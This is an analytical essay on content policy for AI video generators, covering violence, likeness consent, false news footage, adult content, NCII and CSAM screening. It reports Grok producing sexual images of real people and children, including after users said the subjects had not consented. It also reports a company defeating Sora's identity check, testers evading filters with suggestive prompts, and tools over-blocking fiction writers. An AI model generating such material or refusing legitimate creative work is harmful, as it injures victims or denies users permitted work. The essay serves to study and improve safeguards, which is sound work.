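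Some of the most disturbing generated footage contains little or no gore. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* described accounts on X and TikTok that posted strangulation clips, most of them ten seconds long. One account had posted dozens since mid-October 2025. A "teenage girl" cries and struggles until her eyes close and she falls. A filter for blood or exposed organs would not detect anything. Under Adobe's definitions, the clips would probably count as graphic violence because they show a likely lethal attack in detail. They show nothing on the list of gore in Runway's March policy, so a reviewer would have to rely on the policy's ban on graphic violence, a term it doesn't define, or on its stricter standard for children if the girl looked under 18.

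### One sword duel in four versions

Suppose a filmmaker wants a realistic duel between two men in a palace hall, and the generator produces four versions.

In the first clip, the men trade blows until one loses his sword and surrenders. The only sounds are footsteps and clashing swords, and nobody bleeds. In the second, the winner slashes the loser across the chest. Blood soaks the loser's shirt, he cries out and falls, and the clip ends. In the third, the winner's back hides the decisive stroke, but the camera then shows a severed hand and the bone in the loser's wrist for two seconds. In the fourth, the loser is on his knees without a weapon. The winner cuts him again and again for twelve seconds as he begs for his life, and the camera moves between his wounds and his face.

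| Version | Adobe's policy on published work | Runway's policy after November |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bloodless | Mild violence, acceptable anywhere | Acceptable |
| 2. Bloody slash | Moderate violence and moderate gore, kept out of highly visible areas | Probably acceptable |
| 3. Severed hand | Moderate violence and graphic gore, kept out of highly visible areas | Blocked under the list of gore, unless context excuses it |
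| 4. Prolonged mutilation | Torture, never permitted | Blocked |

The policies lead to the same result for the first and last versions. Adobe is stricter on the second, hiding a clip that Runway would probably deliver without conditions. Runway is stricter on the third, blocking a clip that Adobe would keep available to adults who choose to see it. The difference is largely practical, since Adobe can restrict who sees published work, while Runway's filter mostly controls whether the user gets the clip at all.

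Adobe's rule for generation would sort the duels differently again, because it depends on whether a clip glorifies graphic violence or gore. The third version might pass with a horrified witness in the background and fail with a cheering crowd. The BBFC would probably accept the third version in a film rated 15 and require an 18 for the fourth. Drawing the line between those two versions seems most sensible, because the fourth shifts the focus from the fight to a helpless man's pain.

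### Latitude for filmmakers, and its risks

Filmmakers complain about inconsistency as much as strictness. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* summarizes *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), in which Lan Gao and colleagues studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users generally found that the tools blocked plainly malicious content well. But fiction writers reported blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and identical requests sometimes had different outcomes. One user described fearing arbitrary warnings and giving up on the tool. People who post about moderation are more likely to have a grievance, so the posts can't show how common these blocks are, but they do show that over-blocking can lead people to stop attempting legitimate scenes. The researchers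 recommended warnings instead of blocks where possible.

The first argument for strict limits is that generated gore can be used as shock footage, shown to people who didn't choose to see it. People who see a severed hand in a film chose to watch the film, but the same clip on a social network can appear between a recipe and a friend's holiday photos. Judging by the strangulation videos, some people also seem to want to watch suffering for its own sake, and a generator can supply it in any quantity.

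Extremist propaganda is a more serious worry. Graphika's *Close to the Edge* found members of online communities that glorify violence using AI tools to venerate mass killers or encourage further attacks. They relied heavily on Sora before OpenAI announced it would close the product, and made lifelike videos of several school shooters and the Christchurch mosque attacker. The Anti-Defamation League's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* describes tests in which the first Sora and another generator, Hedra, produced videos of people holding a welcome sign for an online subculture that celebrates mass killers. The building behind them was labeled with the name of a school where a massacre took place.

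A smiling portrait of a mass shooter or a group of people with a sign contains no gore at all. Tightening the limit on blood would block more war films and leave this propaganda untouched. Developers therefore need one limit on how intense the violence is and another on glorifying real attacks. With the second limit in place, they can afford to be more generous with the first. A rule along these lines might be:

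> An adult working privately may generate realistic fights and killings, including brief shots of severe wounds. The system blocks a clip that dwells on a person's pain or shows repeated injury to someone who can no longer resist. Screams and sounds of injury count even if the wound is not visible. Public feeds and accounts of users under 18 may contain brief surface wounds but nothing stronger. For every audience, the system blocks clips that present a real attack or its perpetrator as admirable.

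The filmmaker would get the first three duels but not the fourth. The strangulation clips would fail even though they show no blood. "Briefly" and "dwells" still have to be defined in numbers before a classifier can apply them. A developer could start with two seconds for a severe wound, show people versions of different lengths, and adjust the figure, much as the BBFC tested its rating of *The Suicide Squad* on the public.

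The rule has two weaknesses. A serious film about torture might need a scene that the rule forbids, and the director would have to shoot that scene with actors. Someone could also generate six short clips that each stay within the limit and join them into a minute-long scene of cruelty. The system could catch this by checking the whole session, but only if the clips all come from one account.

### Feeds and younger viewers

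Stricter limits for teenagers matter only if the service enforces them, and the tests of Sora 2 were not encouraging. OpenAI had offered the first Sora only to adults, but its successor, an app with a social feed, accepted teenagers. In *Creating with Sora safely*, the company promised to limit mature output for younger users and to filter harmful or age-inappropriate content out of the feed for teen accounts.

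Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reported that teen accounts could generate videos of school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. Ekō, a group that campaigns for corporate accountability, opened four new accounts registered to boys and girls of 13 and 14. According to Futurism, the researchers easily made 22 harmful videos with simple prompts. These videos show that the limits could fail, but calculating how often would also require the number of refused attempts. Better age checks would not have helped, because OpenAI's system already had the ages it needed to apply the stricter limits.

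The recommendation feed failed separately from the video generator. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, a sharply critical blog post about Ekō's findings, described antisemitic caricatures and school-shooter content on the new accounts' recommendation page within three hours of browsing. The researchers hadn't searched for any of it. A teenager who never typed a violent prompt could therefore still see violent clips because the service recommended them. A developer can fix this more easily than the generation problem, because it can keep a clip off the feed whenever the filter's result is uncertain and still leave a copy with the person who made it.

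Common Sense Media, an organization that reviews technology for families, also rated OpenAI's Sora 2 an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers, citing its relative lack of safety features. It used teen test accounts on Grok, the chatbot built into X, and found unacceptable risks in features including image and video generation. The testing included Grok's Kids Mode, so parents can't assume that this setting makes the video generator safe for a child.

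## Depicting real people and real events

A nonviolent clip can still ruin someone, for instance by falsely showing a mayor taking a bribe. Developers have four basic ways to regulate the use of likeness (a recognizable person's face, body or voice). They can ban all depictions of real people, ban only those of public figures, require verified consent from the person depicted, or accept the user's word that the person agreed.

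A complete ban on depicting real people is the easiest rule to write, and OpenAI came close to one when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted uploads of photorealistic people and blocked clips of real people, except for users who had consented through the app. Such a ban is harder to enforce, because a classifier can detect that a face looks photographic but not whether it belongs to a real person. A novelist who uploads an AI-generated portrait of one of her characters could trigger the same filter as a man who uploads a photo of his boss.

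Banning only public figures is more practical, because a developer can compile a list of famous faces. Google does something similar with Omni 1.1 Flash, whose developer documentation prohibits uploading images of "certain recognizable people" but doesn't specify who they are. This approach protects private people least, even though a fake made by a classmate or an ex-husband can hurt them badly and newspapers won't correct it.

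Requiring verified consent protects private people as well as public figures. But everyone depicted has to sign up first, so the model can't depict the dead or politicians who don't want to be mocked.

Taking the user's word that the person depicted has consented takes almost no effort and lets people make a birthday video of their grandmother. It won't stop someone willing to lie, but a user who falsely confirmed consent can't later claim to have misunderstood the rule.

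### How Sora's characters feature worked

Sora's characters feature, first called cameo, was the most elaborate consent system that OpenAI built for video. OpenAI first had new users film themselves in the app from several angles and speak, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The recording captured the person's appearance and voice, and gave OpenAI some evidence that they were present and willing.

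The owner of a character then chose who could use it. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that only the owner could decide this and that the owner could revoke access at any time. Because owners approved users rather than individual scripts, a woman who gave a friend access could have been put in his advertisement for something she disliked. Revoking his access would have prevented new clips but could not have removed copies he had already saved.

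To deal with unwelcome scenes, OpenAI showed owners every video that included their character, even other users' unpublished drafts, and let them delete or report it. This was the most valuable part of the design, because someone making a humiliating clip for a private group chat couldn't hide it from the person in it. But owners had to check the videos themselves, and a comedian who opened her character to all her fans might have had hundreds of drafts to look through.

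OpenAI added stricter settings over time. At launch, owners could set preferences for their character, such as always wearing a fedora. By March 2026, blocking another account also stopped that account from using the owner's character, and OpenAI offered an optional setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. It would have been safer to have this setting on by default and let comedians turn it off, because people who have never thought about the risk are unlikely to look for the setting.

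These controls all depended on the recording coming from the right person. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, reported in October 2025 that it had defeated Sora's identity check within 24 hours, using the likenesses of well-known people. A successful impostor would control the character, so the real person could not see the drafts or revoke access. A specification should therefore include a way for someone without an account to claim their own likeness.

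### Photographs of friends, and Omni's avatars

On March 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that Sora users could make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users first had to attest that they had the right to upload the picture and that the people in it had consented. This was a big change from the launch rules, which required a friend to record a character before appearing in anyone's video.

OpenAI compensated by restricting content more tightly in videos made from photographs than in videos with characters, and more tightly still if someone in the picture looked young. This is sensible because a system with weak evidence of consent should allow only scenes that few people would object to, such as a friend waving from a hot-air balloon. OpenAI closed the app five weeks later, so there was little time to see whether the approach worked.

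Google's avatars for Gemini Omni are closer to Sora's characters but more restrictive. According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, the account owner must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They record their face and voice on a phone, with no other voices or faces in the background. They also have to turn their head on request and, as The Next Web reported, read out a series of numbers. These steps make it harder to submit an old video of someone else.

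Only the owner can use the avatar, so Google doesn't need Sora's sharing permissions or its view of other people's drafts. That may change, since Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better by letting you share them* (2026) found text in the app in July that hinted at a sharing feature. If Google adds one, it should add the draft view at the same time.

| | Sora characters | Photographs in Sora | Omni avatars |
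|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of consent | Recording of face and voice | The user's statement | Recording of face and voice |
| Who can use the likeness | Anyone the owner permits | The user who uploads the picture | Only the owner |
| How the person depicted learns of a clip | Sees all clips and drafts | Has to come across it | Makes it themselves |
| How they can object | Revoke access, delete or report the clip | Report the clip | Delete the recording |

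Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* says that when an owner deletes an avatar, Google removes the recordings from its systems, but videos the owner has already published stay online. Google also removes the recordings automatically after three years without use.

The avatar isn't the only way to put a person into an Omni video. Google describes it as optional and tells users that they can continue uploading their own photos. If a developer verifies people who create avatars but not people who upload photos, dishonest users can avoid verification by uploading a photo. Protecting everyone else therefore still depends on how the developer treats uploaded photos.

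People who find a fake image or video of themselves made with the Gemini app can file a complaint through a Google form. They upload the content, take a selfie and pass a check that they are physically present. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the content. Requesting removal requires a separate report, and Google gives no updates on its investigation. Complainants must have a personal Google account and be at least 18, so a 15-year-old whose classmates have faked a video of her can't use the form.

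### Satire of politicians

A strict consent rule would let politicians veto jokes about themselves. Anyone could get around an exemption for satire by calling a smear a joke, so the system needs a test that it can apply to the clip itself.

One option is to judge whether the scene is possible. Nobody would mistake a president riding a dragon for news, but a president accepting an envelope of cash could pass for a leaked recording. However, plenty of good satire is plausible, and someone can make an impossible scene plausible by cutting the few seconds that show it is impossible.

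Style is a more reliable test, and Google's celebrity filter for Veo already relies on it. A cartoon is still recognizable as a cartoon after someone crops it, and political cartoonists have worked without photorealism for centuries. Television impressionists could fairly object that they use realistic wigs and makeup, but their viewers know which program they are watching, while people who see a reposted clip may not.

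A good default is therefore to allow depictions of politicians in clearly unrealistic styles and to require approval for photorealistic satire, although amateurs would again struggle to get approval. The exception for satire should cover only people with public power or influence, so a cartoon that ridicules a cashier for her weight should fall under the rule on bullying.

### Sora and the dead

OpenAI's launch rules for Sora 2 prohibited depicting public figures who had not opted in, but did not mention the dead. Users soon made realistic clips of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Some videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from police, and others showed him saying racist things. The clips spread quickly, partly because the app was growing quickly. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a post on a University of North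 Carolina law journal site, reports that Sora reached a million downloads in less than five days.

King's daughter Bernice called the use of his image "demeaning, disjointed", according to Fortune (2025). Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. On October 16, 2025, sixteen days after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate announced in a joint statement that Sora would no longer generate videos of him.

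The announcement also changed the rule for other historical figures, who previously had no protection. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that their estates could now ask OpenAI to exclude them. OpenAI maintained that there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness.

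Protecting dead people's likenesses only when their families ask works for a famous family with an organized estate, but it does little for the parents of a murdered student, who may have no lawyer and may learn about the videos from a stranger. By the time a family complains, the clips are already circulating. Michigan Public reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised after the launch to let rights holders opt in to depictions of their likenesses. Requiring opt-in would have been a better default for the recently dead.

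A specification then has to define "recently". In California, a public figure's heirs own the rights to the likeness for 70 years after death. Using the same period worldwide would give reviewers a clear date to check. It would protect King, who died in 1968, until 2038, but would not protect Napoleon. But 70 years is a long time to keep a teacher from showing a class what a famous speech might have looked like. The protest rule's exception for labeled reconstructions could apply here too, if it covers only documented events and words the person spoke. The exception would then allow videos of King's speeches but not of the grocery-store theft.

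### Lookalikes, voices and names the prompt only implies

A user who looks like a famous actor has as much right as anyone to appear in his own videos. A verified recording lets the system establish that the face is his, even if a celebrity filter flags it. He should lose this protection if the clip presents him as the actor, for example with a caption, the actor's voice or a recreated scene from an interview.

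Voices require a separate check. OpenAI scanned transcripts of Sora's generated speech, but a transcript contains only the words. If a clip shows an empty street while a well-known newsreader's voice announces a bank collapse, neither the frames nor the transcript reveals whose voice it is. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting what users upload. Google's Omni 1.1 Flash API, for example, doesn't support audio references and ignores the sound in reference videos. Users can still describe a famous voice in words, so the system should compare the finished soundtrack with the voices it is supposed to protect.

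Prompts can also identify someone without naming them. "The reigning British monarch" refers to one man, and a list of blocked names won't contain the phrase. Testers of the first Sora used suggestive prompts and metaphors similarly, relying on the model to infer their meaning. Removing a name can also fail to prevent a likeness. Sora's prompt rewriter replaced names with specific attributes, and if those include a politician's age, hairstyle, office and usual jacket, the generator might recreate her from the description.

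A language model can handle such prompts better than a word list can. It can identify whom a viewer would expect to see and apply the rule as if the user had typed the name. The output filter should then check the face, because the generator may produce a celebrity even when neither the prompt nor its rewrite refers to one. Private people rarely cause this problem, since a generator is unlikely to have learned their faces. The main risk for them comes from uploaded photographs.

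### Likeness law

In the United States, the right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their identity, varies by state. The NO FAKES Act would add a national rule, which McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) describes as a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, and Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reported in July that it was moving to the full Senate.

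The NO FAKES Act would require online platforms to remove AI-generated deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It covers ordinary people as well as celebrities. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, included students among those who need protection from impersonation, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

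The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026) argued for the group in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Some senators on the committee raised related First Amendment questions but expected to resolve them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The worry is reasonable because a platform that risks liability for leaving a clip online, but not for removing it, will probably take down a lot of satire to be safe.

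Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, through an amendment to its copyright law. The right would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their body, face and voice, and would last for 50 years after death. The proposal included exceptions for satire and parody.

These proposals make records of consent more important for developers. A license is limited in scope, so the developer should store who agreed, to which uses and until when. Sora's characters recorded most of this through their settings. A ticked box next to a photograph records only what the uploader claimed. Developers would still need rules about events under both the American and Danish proposals, because a false news clip can do great damage without showing any identifiable person.

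### False footage of events

OpenAI's 2024 election filter for the first Sora checked the user's inputs and one frame per second of the finished video. OpenAI aimed to block election clips that depicted fraudulent, unethical or illegal activity, and to flag visual styles and filters that could make an election video misleading.

The filter had 98.23 percent recall and 88.80 percent precision on about 500 synthetic examples. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the filter's precision depends on the share of requests that break the rule. OpenAI didn't publish that share for the test. If it was half, the filter caught about 246 of 250 violations and wrongly flagged about 31 of 250 harmless examples, or one in eight. If it made errors at the same rates on traffic in which one request in a thousand was deceptive, more than 99 percent of its flags would be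 wrong. It would do better in practice, because most real requests have nothing to do with elections and are easier to clear than the test examples.

For Sora 2, OpenAI tested the output checks on a broader category, "violative political persuasion". The checks blocked 95.52 percent of the unsafe videos and correctly allowed 98.67 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI used different prompts and a different category from its earlier test, so the results don't show that the newer system was worse at catching violations.

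An outside test was much less favorable. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 such claims, and it produced videos for 16. One video showed an election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots. The official was invented, so a rule on likeness would not have stopped the clip. The sample was small, and NewsGuard deliberately chose claims it knew to be false, so the result shows how easily a determined person could get false news footage, not how often ordinary users made it.

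NewsGuard's figure is also hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two may disagree about what the filter should have blocked. If a prompt describes a man tearing up ballots without presenting the scene as news, a filter could correctly allow it as fiction under its rules. NewsGuard would still count the clip as a failure because it illustrates a false claim. An audit is most useful to a developer when the auditor publishes the prompts, so that reviewers can distinguish gaps in the rules from filter errors.

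### Why a filter can't check the caption

Suppose a user asks for a video of a warehouse burning at night, made to look as if it was filmed on a phone from across the street. The filter checks the prompt, any uploads, the frames and the sound, and finds nothing wrong. Three hours after the user downloads the clip, someone posts it with the caption "Polling station on fire, stay away".

If a user adds a false caption to a generated clip, the filter can't catch the lie, because the caption didn't exist when the filter ran. A larger or more accurate classifier wouldn't help, since that information isn't in the file. Another user could enter the same prompt for a film about arson and receive an identical clip, so a filter that gives the same output for the same input has to allow both users or block both.

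The person who writes the caption may not be the person who made the clip. A filmmaker could post the fire labeled as a visual effect, and a stranger could repost it as real footage a month later, during an election. Checking the filmmaker's account history or asking about her intentions would not prevent this.

In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI relied on provenance markers for deceptive content that classifiers can't easily detect. Platforms are better placed to detect it because they have both the clip and its caption.

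A generator's filter can still catch a claim made within the clip, such as by the broadcaster's logo in the protest example or a voice that announces the date. If a user first asks for the plain fire and then for a "live" banner, the second request adds the missing claim.

### Changing what someone said

Editing speech in real footage is more dangerous than generating a scene from scratch. A real interview already has the right face, room, lighting and microphone, and people may remember seeing it. If someone changes "we will not raise taxes" to "we will raise taxes", almost everything in the clip is still real. A journalist who checks will find that the interview took place on that date, which seems to confirm the fake.

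Google DeepMind restricted this function when it released Omni Flash in May 2026, and Google's documentation for version 1.1 lists the resulting limits. Voice editing isn't supported. Users can extend an uploaded video of someone talking, but they can't add more dialogue to it. They can add speech when they extend a video that Omni generated, which contains no real statement to falsify.

The restriction prevents honest users from doing things like correcting a mispronounced name in a company's training video or dubbing its founder's speech into Spanish with Omni. But they can do the work in other ways, such as recording the sentence again, while the victim of a convincing edit may never fully undo the damage. Google was right to hold this function back when it released the others.

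The limits on dialogue apply to uploaded videos, and Google lists no similar limit for photographs. Private people could therefore be less protected when the source is a photograph, although a talking photograph has no original interview to make it credible. A specification should cover both videos and photographs and prohibit new speech for any real person who hasn't agreed to it.

Google already allows new speech when the speaker has agreed. In its video editor Google Vids, users can type a message and have their own avatar deliver it, and Google restricts each avatar to the account holder's likeness. Google could extend this principle to editing by letting people change their own words in their own footage. Omni would then have to match the speaker in the video to the avatar recording. Google promises not to use those recordings to identify anyone, so it would have to ask users for a new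 permission.

### Six requests

The decisions below assume a general-purpose service for adults that marks every clip as AI-generated. They apply the tests of style, consent and evidence described above.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A photorealistic prime minister juggling unpaid bills | Offer a cartoon version | Satire deserves room, but a realistic clip could pass as a recording after cropping |
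| The user's sister blowing out candles, from a photograph, with the user's word that she agreed | Generate, with strict limits on later edits | The evidence of consent is weak, but few people would object to the scene |
| A singer who died in 2024 performing a new song | Block unless the estate has given permission | The death is recent, and the performance never happened |
| "The reigning British monarch" shoplifting, realistic, with no name in the prompt | Block, and offer an invented king | The description identifies a real person as clearly as his name would |
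| An uploaded interview in which a minister should now announce her resignation | Block | The edit puts false words into a genuine record |
| A warehouse fire at night, with no place, date or logo | Generate, but refuse a later request for a "live" news banner | The clip makes no false claim until someone adds one |

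## Sexual content and the protection of children

Developers often put all sexual material under one heading. For the first Sora, OpenAI prohibited "explicit sexual content, including non-consensual intimate imagery". That wording groups a love scene between two fictional adults with a faked nude of a colleague, although only the faked nude has a victim. A specification needs separate rules for sexual content involving adults, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

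| | Sexual content with adults | NCII | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the case | The kind of product the developer wants to offer | Whether the person depicted agreed to this clip | Whether anyone in the clip appears to be a child |
| Possible exceptions | Art, medicine, education, or an adult service | None without explicit consent | None |
| Response | Block, or offer a milder scene | Block, and penalize the account | Block, report, and close the account |

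Runway's March policy comes close to this arrangement, with separate clauses for adult nudity, NCII and CSAM. Runway reports any CSAM it becomes aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, and suspends all associated accounts indefinitely. The same response to a request for a nude statue would be wildly out of proportion, which is a good practical reason to keep the rules separate.

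The rule on CSAM should depend on how old a person looks, whatever age the prompt gives. Otherwise a user could evade the rule by typing "aged 20" and describing a child.

### Whether to allow adult content

The best argument for allowing sexual content is that a scene between invented adults harms nobody in it. Mainstream films, life-drawing classes and lessons on checking for breast cancer all contain nudity. Runway's March policy bans "adult nudity" with no exception for any of these. A ban may also push adults who want legal erotica toward services with weaker protection against NCII and CSAM.

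The argument for banning all nudity is that the filter then only has to recognize nudity. If a service allows explicit scenes, the filter also has to determine whether the people are real, whether they consented and whether they are adults, and the frames don't reliably show any of this. Mistaking a 16-year-old for an adult could then release CSAM, whereas under a full ban the same mistake usually does no damage because the nudity filter should block the clip anyway.

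Even a ban on sexual content doesn't stop all of it. In tests of Sora 2 with adversarial prompts, OpenAI blocked 96.04 percent of the unsafe sexual clips that didn't use a real person's likeness and 98.40 percent of those that did. It is right to miss fewer of the clips that use a real person's likeness, because those have a victim, but letting through about one in 62 is still a lot when people keep trying.

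For a general-purpose service, the ban is the safer default. A developer who wants to serve adults could allow explicit scenes only from text prompts, with invented people who are clearly adults, and disable uploads in that mode to keep out photographs of real people.

### Grok Imagine

Elon Musk's company xAI took a much more permissive approach. Its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and users of Musk's social network X could have the Grok chatbot edit photographs of real people. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how people used Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress children in photos and put them in sexualized positions. Ordinary photos posted online were enough to make sexualized images, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, and the targets included celebrities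 and politicians.

Estimates of the scale measure different things. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 CSAM images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people presented as women, according to Computer Weekly. Minimal attire includes swimwear, so the 53 percent figure does not measure illegal content. Neither estimate shows how much video Grok made.

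Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, noted that by January 15 X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* adds that X blocked such images in countries where they are illegal and limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Location is a poor basis for a rule about consent, since a user in a country where these images are legal could still make one of a woman in London without her consent. Charging for the tools makes users easier to trace, but it doesn't require her consent either.

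The changes also didn't fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter can rarely tell from a picture whether someone consented, but here users had stated the lack of consent in the prompt. This suggests that the rule was missing or unenforced, more than that violations were hard to detect. Staffing may partly explain this. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle.

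Regulators moved quickly at first. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide in January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. But on February 3 it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The UK's Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act does not cover the production of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

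Ofcom then audited Grok on X with its own accounts and devices. It found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still reach pornography, and X fixed this. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law.

The European Commission's investigation had also produced no outcome by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports, which EU law requires, mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". A developer who builds a generator into a social network should assess the two together, because the network supplies both the photographs and the audience.

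### Laws on nudification and NCII

The EU now regulates AI generators directly. Its ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Making such material is lawful only with the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause bans systems that generate CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

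The ban doesn't cover invented adults, so developers can still choose whether to allow erotica without real people. It also requires the person's consent to "that generation or manipulation", so a general permission to use someone's likeness, like the kind Sora's characters feature recorded, would not be enough for a sexual clip. The phrase "intimate parts" may not cover pictures that put a woman in a bikini, as many of the Grok images did. A developer should ban those edits anyway, because the woman didn't agree to them either.

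Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that general-purpose generators can stay on the EU market if they have adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). Enforcement has barely begun, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites after the ban took effect.

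The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The removal duty does not apply to a generator with no public feed, and it starts only when the victim, or someone acting for them, finds the material and requests its removal.

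A study of the European Parliament suggests that this is a serious weakness. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. It confirmed that manipulated images were online for only eight members, all women. Many of the other results were leftover search entries or pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography. Most of the harm the study describes is on small, often offshore sites, which are hard for victims to find and unlikely to answer them. The UK and the US require removal within 48 hours, but the EU has no fixed deadline.

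The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offense in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Adapting or distributing AI models designed to generate CSAM is also illegal in the UK, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. In January, the government confirmed earlier plans to ban nudification tools, but Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, asked whether a ban would cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok.

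### The growth of AI-generated abuse videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds and helps remove CSAM, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels*, 2026). It later revised the 2025 figure to 3,443. Of these videos, 65 percent fell into Category A, the most severe class under UK law, compared with 43 percent of other abuse videos (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

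The IWF's total for AI images and videos together rose only 14 percent in 2025, to 8,029. If it counted both years the same way, still images must have fallen while videos rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that still images then rose again, to 6,310 assessed in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The half-year figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so the 2025 video count is the latest. All these figures count only what analysts found, so the true totals are surely higher.

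Children are also reporting suspected sexual fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The children judged whether an image was fake. Not every image met the legal definition of CSAM, but a 14-year-old whose classmates are sharing a faked nude needs help whether or not the image meets that definition.

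### How screening for CSAM works

Screening usually begins with the files a user uploads. The system computes a hash of each file, a short string of digits that identifies it, and compares it with a database of hashes from known abuse material. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so screening tools also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The system compares two perceptual hashes digit by digit and reports a match if fewer than a set number differ. A developer can check uploads this way without storing any abuse images.

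For Sora, OpenAI used Safer, a tool from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, to find matches with known abuse material. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches and reported them to NCMEC. Matching catches someone who tries to animate a known abuse photograph, but it doesn't catch new material. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, the first AI abuse videos the foundation encountered, in early 2024, were adult pornography in which someone had replaced a woman's face with that of a known child victim. The altered frames were new, so a database of the child's earlier images might not have matched them.

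Classifiers cover part of this gap by estimating whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. OpenAI ran Thorn's classifier on uploads, along with its own model for detecting sexual content involving minors in text, images and video. A classifier's score is less certain than a hash match, so a person may need to review the result before the company accuses a user of a serious crime.

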